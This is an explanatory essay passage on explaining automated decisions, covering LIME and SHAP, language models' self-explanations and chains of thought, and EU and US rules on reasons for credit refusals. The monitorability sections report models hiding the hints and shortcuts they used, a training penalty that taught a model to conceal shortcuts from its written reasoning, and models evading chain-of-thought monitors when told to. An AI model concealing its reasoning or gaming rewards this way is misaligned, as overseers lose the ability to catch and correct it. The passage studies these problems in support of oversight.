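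Changing how the data are recorded can affect the numbers too. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands and kept the classifier fixed. Across the six conditions tested, the predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but 45% to 94% of cases kept the same class and had a large change in SHAP values. LIME's values for age usually changed no more than they did when Patel reran LIME, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. On this evidence, a bank would be safer giving an applicant the leading reasons than exact percentages for each.

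### Whether the scores predict what the model does

Agreement between methods wouldn't prove them right, since they could share a mistake. A stricter test is whether an explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as requiring importance scores to predict the effects of changes within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. LIME and SHAP can easily violate this second condition by generating unrealistic inputs, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job.

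The faithfulness of importance rankings varies widely between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and random rankings get about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California house prices. For models that predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, the scores fell to 0.29 and 0.31, still well above chance. A user who had seen only the housing scores would overestimate how faithful the rankings are on the wine data.

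*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by comparing each feature's score with the effect of altering that feature. The size of the score correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28), and its sign didn't reliably predict the effect's direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

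In the most favourable recent result, Hong and Roth found that a judge model predicts other language models' answers better when told which sentence of a passage was most influential. Naming that sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, whereas naming the most influential word or phrase changed it by about one point at most. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about two points. These explanations can therefore help predict behaviour, but fluent writing does not make up for missing context.

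### Whether an approximation makes a model transparent

Rudin argues that a fully faithful explanation would equal the model and so make the model redundant. This argument is strongest against a simple model used to stand in for a complicated one. It has less force against a counterfactual, which describes only one changed application. The bank can test the counterfactual by entering that application, with its one late payment, and seeing whether the network approves it. The argument also has less force against Shapley values, which only divide up one output and don't replace the model.

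Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on facts the model never uses, and this objection is harder to answer. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations. That name suits them, and it would also make the district's share of −0.15 less misleading. COMPAS could still be unfair, because unequal results can be objectionable even if race isn't an input.

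Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these approximations to scientific models. Newtonian physics fails at very large and very small scales, but it is good enough for most engineering and safe to use because people know where it fails. Users of LIME seldom know where its approximations fail. For example, the line through the network's results for one, two and three late payments predicts a probability of 0.07 for an applicant with four, but the network gives 0.37. An applicant might extend the line that far, though an expert who knew its range wouldn't.

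Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore consider approximations useful to experts but doubt their value to the people a decision affects. For those people they prefer counterfactuals, the method they had proposed, partly because a program can compute a counterfactual exactly. In a later chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt describes an approximation as a tool for deriving explanatory statements rather than as an explanation. He also distinguishes explaining a model's functionality, or what goes on inside it, from explaining its behaviour.

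Creel counts LIME as partial functional transparency, and rightly observes that a full trace of the network would be useless to a doctor, while LIME might prompt a good question, such as why toe injuries count towards a diagnosis of myopia. But the doctor could ask that question knowing only how the output varies with toe injuries. The last two rules in the table have the same LIME weights but differ in how they treat an applicant who fixes one problem, so the weights alone don't reveal even a small part of the algorithm.

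Lipton values post-hoc explanations even when they reveal no mechanism. He compares them to advice from a PhD supervisor, who helps a student more by giving reasons than by just naming a conference to submit to. But he asks researchers to state what an explanation is for and show that it serves that purpose. The husky experiment meets that standard for spotting one obvious flaw, and Hong and Roth's sentences meet it for predicting answers. Neither result shows that an explanation would help a refused applicant discover that the bank had treated her unfairly.

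Lipton also warns against designing explanations to satisfy people, and notes that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can design a biased model so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal its bias. The model can give unbiased predictions on the cases these methods invent, because those cases often look unlike real ones. Even an honest bank has to choose the neighbourhood, the reference group and the measure of distance. An outsider can't check the explanation unless the bank discloses those choices and lets someone run the model.

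## Models that state their own reasons

People explain their decisions without being transparent in any of Lipton's three senses. A language model can give reasons too, so the bank can ask the model for them and doesn't need a separate program to compute them.

Lipton discusses an early system in which one model played a game and a second model explained its strategy in words. The second model learned by imitating human players' explanations, so he warned that its own might be plausible without describing what the first model did. A modern language model both makes decisions and explains them, but it too learns to explain largely from what people have written about their own reasons.

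Language models produce two kinds of text that look like reasons. A self-explanation is the model's statement of why it gave an answer, written with the answer or after it. A chain of thought is what the model writes while working towards the answer. If the bank asked a model to apply its formula, the chain of thought might include "0.8 × 2 = 1.6", and in its later self-explanation the model might tell the applicant that two late payments were the main problem. The chain of thought can affect the decision, because the model uses the text it has already written as input for each new word. An explanation written after the answer can't affect that answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly.

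### Early evidence of missing causes

Researchers first tested such explanations with misleading cues. They asked a question twice, once with a cue that should make no difference, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the cue reliably moves the answer from B to C, a faithful explanation has to mention the professor. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports tests of this type in which the cues swayed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the cues and gave other reasons for the new answers.

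In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models also often used a hint without mentioning it, so writing out reasons before answering didn't guarantee that the models stated their real ones.

Anthropic's circuit study of the same year found a different kind of mismatch. The researchers traced two parallel calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, but when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model had presumably read many descriptions of that method and none of its own features, so there is no need to suspect deceit. Its explanation was wrong about the calculation but would still help someone predict its other sums, since both methods give the right total.

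Cue tests have become less informative as models improve, because they show nothing about a model's explanations when the model ignores the cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem". The paper instead measures how much explanations help someone predict a model's ordinary decisions.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues used a version of the counterfactual simulation test. A model reads a short description of a case, such as a heart patient's age group, type of chest pain and blood pressure, then answers yes or no and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, reads the case and the answer and predicts the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

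The cases came from seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and the others covered employees who might quit, incomes, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Except in the dilemmas, which needed separate handling, each similar case was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. Using real records avoids a common problem with artificially edited ones, which can describe patients who make no medical sense. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

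They tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and averaged the results of five predictors. Their measure is normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, mistakes fall from 30 to 21, a 30% reduction. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30, since mistakes fall from 10 to 7. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

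Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The table shows six of the 18 models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
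|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but above a modest size, more capable models did no better than less capable ones. Longer reasoning slightly raised the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

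No explanation could bring the gain to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible result by imagining a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer. It would achieve a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35%. Most of the shortfall from 100% must therefore come from the explanations or from the predictors failing to make full use of them.

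Part of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often answers would change. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer sound firm.

Better predictors showed this habit less and gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of about 23%, while the weaker Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. The best models of late 2026 might gain even less, although Mayne and colleagues note that a more capable predictor could get more out of the same explanation.

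### Explanations that mislead

The gain varied widely by subject. Averaged over all 18 models, it was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%.

A model's explanation of its decision can mislead. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the same principle meant going straight and killing the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men.

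A preference for saving women would explain both choices, but the stated principle can't. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes it less likely that this pair of answers was a fluke. Someone who read only the first explanation would have seen a respectable moral principle and no sign that sex mattered.

Across the 18 models, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with the frontier models at around 7%. Some of these cases may reflect inconsistent answers rather than bad explanations, since nobody can predict answers that vary at random.

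Mayne and colleagues also found that, in the income data, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that explanations mislead mostly because models describe poorly how they weigh the relevant facts, and not usually because the explanations hide a social bias. But the measure is too coarse to rule out such a bias. One as small as the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions would hardly change how predictable a model was on average.

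### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models' explanations help a predictor only as any sensible explanation might, by pointing out what matters in heart disease or lending. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5, with a gain of 35.9% from its own explanations against 31.7% from the replacements, and smallest for Gemma 3, with 35.0% against 33.2%. The advantage remained when the outside model was more capable.

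They attribute this to privileged access, meaning a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent but small. For GPT-5, an explanation written by another model produced almost nine-tenths of the gain.

The result can also be read less ambitiously, because the outside model was explaining its own answer, and two models can agree for different reasons. If one refuses an applicant mainly because of debt and the other mainly because of late payments, the second model's explanation is a poor guide to the first model, even if both explanations are correct. The result is therefore good evidence that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model. But the model could have provided this without observing its own calculation, by looking at the case again and judging it by the same habits.

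Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models on the same records of one model's behaviour. Their outsider could learn from many examples, whereas the outsiders in Mayne and colleagues' comparison shared only a single answer with the model they were describing. A model may describe itself better than an outsider only until the outsider has enough data.

### Why the simulation studies disagree

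Three studies from 2026 compared explanations with chains of thought, and each reached a different result. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users helped predictors more than the models' chains of thought did. They suggest that asking for an explanation makes the model name the important facts, which may be hard to find in a longer text.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth found the opposite. They gave three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Short explanations written after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24.

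Their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found almost no difference between chains of thought and explanations. Its yes-or-no questions required some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and the follow-ups were altered versions of those questions. For a weaker judge model, Hong and Roth report an average improvement of 30 points from chains of thought and 32 from explanations. For a stronger judge, the improvements were 15 and 16 points.

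Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In the Wikipedia study, a brief reason for the first answer may be irrelevant to the second question, while a chain of thought often covers more of the passage. In one example, the model noted in its chain of thought that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when the Eastern office was founded. Without the chain of thought, the judge had predicted that the model would give a date, but with it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

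The judge could have checked the passage itself, so in this case the chain of thought mainly helped it read the passage. Hong and Roth tested how common this was by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking about another model's answers. Llama 3's chain of thought raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers, so roughly three-quarters of the benefit wasn't specific to Llama. This agrees with Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations from outside models do nearly as well as a model's own.

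The sizes of the gains aren't comparable across studies either. In the yes-or-no study, the judge first decided whether it had enough information to infer the answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because it often declined to answer and declining counted against it. An explanation could then raise the score by making the judge more willing to answer.

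Most of the predictors in these studies were language models, and it is uncertain how well they stand in for people. Hong and Roth also included human participants in the yes-or-no study, telling them to predict a "robot's" answers instead of giving their own. This test used 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, each with seven follow-ups. The explanations improved people's predictions too.

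Karvonen and colleagues had a less encouraging result: free-text explanations misled strong predictors. However, they had selected the behaviour they tested because it was strange. An explanation that names the usual considerations helps when a model decides for the usual reasons, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a model miscalculated a range because of the names of two parameters.

### When a chain of thought shows the reasoning

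People read a chain of thought to learn what happened inside the model on one occasion. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out the conditions for this to work. The first three are that the model needs to write its reasoning down, that people can read it, and that it is faithful.

Most language models have a limited number of layers in which to calculate each word. If a problem takes more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as inputs for later words. A capable model could probably apply the bank's four-parameter formula without writing anything down, but for a long proof or a large program it would normally have to write out some of the work, which a reader could follow. Any change that lets a model calculate more between words makes this writing less necessary.

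A model's reasoning can become harder to read even when the model still writes it all down. Davies and Bearman cite evidence of models drifting from standard English and using words in ways human readers find unnatural. When OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of some misbehaving AI agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them.

Text can be readable and necessary and still be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this happens, each with its own test:

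- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it. Researchers look for this with cue tests like Turpin and colleagues'.
- The model needs to write something in order to calculate, but the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers alter or remove part of the text and see whether the answer changes as it should.
- The text carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers reword it without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse.

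For the second test, suppose the bank's model writes that two late payments lowered the applicant's score by 1.6 points, reaches a total of −0.4 and refuses the loan. A researcher changes 1.6 to 0.8 and lets the model continue. If it relied on the written figure, it should now reach a score of 0.4 and approve the loan. One reason to use several tests is that a second refusal would be ambiguous, since the decision may not have depended on the text, or the model may have corrected the wrong figure.

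A model that passed all of these tests would still be mostly opaque, because even a faithful chain of thought is only an outline of one run.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Companies rely on chains of thought to supervise their models. A monitor, usually another model, reads the text for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers call a model monitorable if this works well. Davies and Bearman mention a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said its monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

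This kind of supervision is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The full results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, even when the monitor has the full context.

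Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. That weakens the first of their conditions, because text the model doesn't need is a less reliable record of its reasoning. Press reports attributed the change to a "looped" design that does more of the reasoning internally, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this.

OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection. These tests show what it can do when instructed, but not that it does so on its own. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. The drop in flags is hard to interpret because, if the system that raised them relied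 partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less there.

Other companies describe smaller changes. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version, but its tests also show unfaithful reasoning becoming less common in more powerful models. Google found Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative. It also found that Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the text. This comparison is less reassuring because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any other current model, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

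Google has also provided unusually direct evidence of how training can make a chain of thought less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to a passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end.

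During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better when it was probably behaving worse. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

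This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect in other settings. A penalty on what a model writes can reduce the penalised words without reducing the behaviour they describe. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise the content of its models' reasoning. Similarly, a bank that penalised its model for mentioning religion in a loan decision might get rationales that never mentioned religion, even though the decisions still depended on it.

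### What developers could disclose

Outsiders know about these changes mainly because the companies chose to report them. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish one measure for each condition that monitoring depends on. They add two conditions about the monitor to the three about the text itself.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down and needs to | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and relevant details of the model's design |
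| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after the later stages of training |
| A monitor can catch harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading the text adds something to watching the model's actions | The monitor's performance with actions alone, text alone and both |

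The last measure would show whether the text is worth protecting. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions when it sees only the actions, and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the next model's figures are 60% and 65%, the text has lost most of its value for monitoring, even if it reads as fluently as before.

Davies and Bearman chose these five measures from 21 candidates by scoring each on how informative and practical it was, and consulted about ten other researchers. When they audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, every measure had been published by at least one company, though none had published all five. This is good evidence that the proposal is feasible. But the published numbers are hard to compare because the companies use different tests and definitions. Coverage is weakest for faithfulness, and none of the three companies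 reports a comprehensive set of tests for it. Outsiders can already apply Mayne and colleagues' measure, which Davies and Bearman cite as a possible way to compare models.

Access to the raw text is the most important item, since nobody outside the company can check the other four results without it. It is also the item companies have most reason to resist, because competitors could use the text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with the evaluator METR.

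Disclosure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Davies and Bearman hope that if companies published these figures, a decline would hurt their reputations, but they acknowledge that OpenAI reported Astra's decline, attracted considerable criticism and released the model anyway. The measures also describe only a model's general tendencies. A regulator could use them to judge how much to trust the reasoning that a bank's model writes, but a refused applicant would still not know whether the reasons in her letter were the ones that decided her case.

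## What the law requires to be explained to people affected

An applicant refused by a bank can sometimes use the law to get reasons the bank would rather not give. The main European and American rules each specify who must receive information and roughly what it must cover. None requires transparency in general, or that anyone be able to follow the whole model.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

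The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. It didn't matter that the operator, rather than the agency, refused the contract. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court had held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company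 "draws strongly" on it.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had met its obligations even though it had disclosed nothing new, so CK went back to court.

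The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In Lipton's terms, the expert wanted to make the score simulatable for CK.

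The Vienna court had good reason to want to check the information CK had received. That information described her credit standing as very good, while the actual profile rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### What the court decided

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and a company can't refuse to give one on the grounds that its system is complex.

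Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a national court might instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. The court also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the actual profile differed from the result it had reported to CK.

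*How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (Yeung and Weller, 2018) follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in separating information, such as the time of day, from reasons, which answer a "why" question. A good explanation must also be one its audience could understand with reasonable effort. The distinction fits the ruling because a formula gives an expert the reasons for a refusal but is only information to many applicants.

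The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, since an explanation of some other procedure doesn't meet the court's definition. But the court's own example, a counterfactual, may not meet that definition either. Models that follow different rules can share the same counterfactuals, so a counterfactual may not reveal which procedure was used. The court left national courts to decide whether a counterfactual is enough in each case.

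A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that this conflicts with the GDPR, because a country can't decide in advance what must be judged case by case.

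The imaginary bank might object that competitors could copy its formula. A judge could read the formula in private and let the bank tell the applicant only what would have changed her result. But if the bank told her that she needed either 13,300 more in income or a debt ratio 0.1 lower, a competitor could work out how the formula weighs income against debt ratio.

### Two notices for the same refusal

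Suppose the bank's computer refuses the applicant with two late payments. This notice would probably fail:

> We have declined your application. Your score was 2 + 0.03 × income in thousands − 4 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments. We converted it to a probability using 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). We decline applications with a probability below 0.5.

The notice is accurate, and the bank's credit analyst could check the result in a minute. But it doesn't give the values the bank used for this applicant, and many people couldn't apply the formula even if it did. The bank would still have to show that the notice was intelligible to the applicant, so arguing that four parameters don't make a "complex" formula seems a weak defence.

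This one would probably pass:

> Our computer declined your loan application automatically. It used three facts about you: your income (40,000), your debt ratio (0.5) and the number of late payments on your record (2). A lower income, a higher debt ratio and more late payments all count against an applicant. We would have approved the loan if your record had shown one late payment instead of two, or your debt ratio had been 0.4, or your income had been about 54,000, with the other facts unchanged. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask a member of staff to review it.

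The second notice contains none of the formula's parameters, yet it gives the applicant more of the information she needs. If the bank used its neural network, it could find similar counterfactuals by running altered applications through it. It would need to word the sentence about what counts against an applicant more carefully, because a network may treat the same fact differently in different cases. If the bank used a language model, it couldn't safely put the model's own rationale in the letter without testing it.

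### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank's neural network would clearly be an AI system, though the bank's four-parameter formula is arguably too simple to count. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys its network from a software company is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both.

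The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover the system's purpose, expected accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. They must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so this item alone doesn't require the system to have such features. A loan officer might learn from the instructions that a probability of 0.40 is unreliable for self-employed applicants, but not why the network gave 0.40 to a particular applicant.

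Providers must also write technical documentation that shows how a system complies with the Act. It goes to national authorities and the bodies that certify systems, but the duty gives applicants no right to see it. The amended Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* gives applicants their own right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that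 the right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

Suppose a loan officer writes, "Our system estimated a 40% chance that you would repay, and I gave this more weight than your long history with the bank." That explains the system's role and the officer's decision, but not the estimate. Müller similarly describes the present aim of explainable AI as enabling people who use a system to explain the decisions they base on it. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants Article 86 to give people enough insight to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard the officer's letter is inadequate, because the applicant can't challenge the estimate without knowing what it was based on. It isn't clear from the wording of Article 86 whether such a letter would be enough.

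### Which duties apply now

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. The requirements on transparency to deployers and on documentation now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law's preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

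Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes that design significantly. A bank could therefore still be using an undocumented network in 2029.

The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. The right to an explanation therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, which is also the date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and a court may have to decide whether to accept that argument.

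The GDPR provisions behind CK's case haven't changed, but a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's version would stop treating fully automated decisions as prohibited except in limited cases. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council takes that position into negotiations over the final text, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

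### American notices of refusal

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, and applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Regulation B requires the lender to give the "principal" reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

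Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must name a principal factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to explain how the factor affected the decision, so "length of residence" can be enough. A notice that listed only "late payments" and "debt ratio" would therefore probably satisfy Regulation B, though it might not explain enough for the European court.

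The commentary also allows more than one way to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average applicant. In the earlier SHAP example, this makes late payments the main reason, because the refused applicant loses the most points for them. Or the lender can compare her with people who only just qualified. If they typically had an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments, she falls short of them only on debt, by 0.4 points, so late payments wouldn't be listed at all. Both notices would reflect the formula accurately, but they would give the applicant different things to dispute.

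Regulation B makes no exception for complex models. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, said in a circular that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity to excuse vague or missing reasons. The circular was only guidance, and the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so the Act and the regulation are safer sources on lenders' obligations.

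The European and American rules have different strengths and gaps:

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it mainly secures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | A reason to contest | She usually can't check that the explanation is faithful |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Help with using and auditing the system | The applicant receives nothing |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Authorities and certifying bodies | A record to audit | It describes the system, not her case |
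| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | A reason to contest | It may explain the officer's decision but not the score |
| Regulation B | The applicant | A reason to contest | The lender needn't say what would have changed the result |

### Reasons that a person can dispute

In 2016, when the GDPR was new, Lipton argued that such explanations must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions if people are to contest decisions. He said there must also be a way to challenge those propositions and to change the decision if they are false. "Your overall profile does not meet our criteria" fails this standard because no evidence the applicant could produce would count against it.

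The bank's second notice is better because it states that the applicant has two late payments, which she can check against her own records. If a data feed counted one late payment twice, she can prove it and the decision should change. The notice also states that she would have been approved with one fewer late payment, but only someone who can run the model can test that. She may also think it unfair to penalise a late payment that happened while she was in hospital. Records can't settle whether it is unfair, so she needs a person at the bank with the authority to hear her case and overrule the computer.

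Yeung and Weller point out that even a true explanation doesn't establish that a decision was lawful. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant "We refused you because of your religion", and the refusal would still be illegal. To justify a refusal, the bank must also show that its reasons meet the legal criteria, which include taking no forbidden factor into account.

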